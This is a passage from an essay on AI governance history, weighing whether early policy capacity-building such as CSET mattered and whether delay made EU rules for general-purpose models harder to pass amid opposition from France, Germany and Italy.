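The record shows that capacity-building produced people whom governments hired and who could write usable proposals within months. There is no comparison case in which Washington lacked CSET, so we can't know what would have happened without these people. Officials frightened by ChatGPT would have found other advisers, and some of them might have reached the same conclusions.

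It is equally hard to say whether an adviser who ignored Flynn's advice and proposed rules for advanced models in 2019 would have persuaded anyone. Toner found at the time that officials were sceptical of general AI, and the most capable public language model could barely stay on topic for a page. Officials probably would not have read a detailed proposal, and they might later have remembered a bad one.

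The best reason to think that waiting did harm is what happened in Brussels. The European Commission was already writing an AI law in 2020, so an adviser did not need to persuade it to take up the subject. A short passage on general-purpose models would have met little organised opposition then. By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models, partly to protect their own new companies. One of these, Mistral, had not existed when the Commission published its draft. Brundage had warned in 2017 that these questions would be easier to address before people had interests to defend.

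The EU's rules eventually passed, two and a half years after the first draft. Whether that was too late depends on when transformative AI arrives. Europe probably has decades to improve the law if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right. If Kokotajlo is right, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, only about a year before it would need it.
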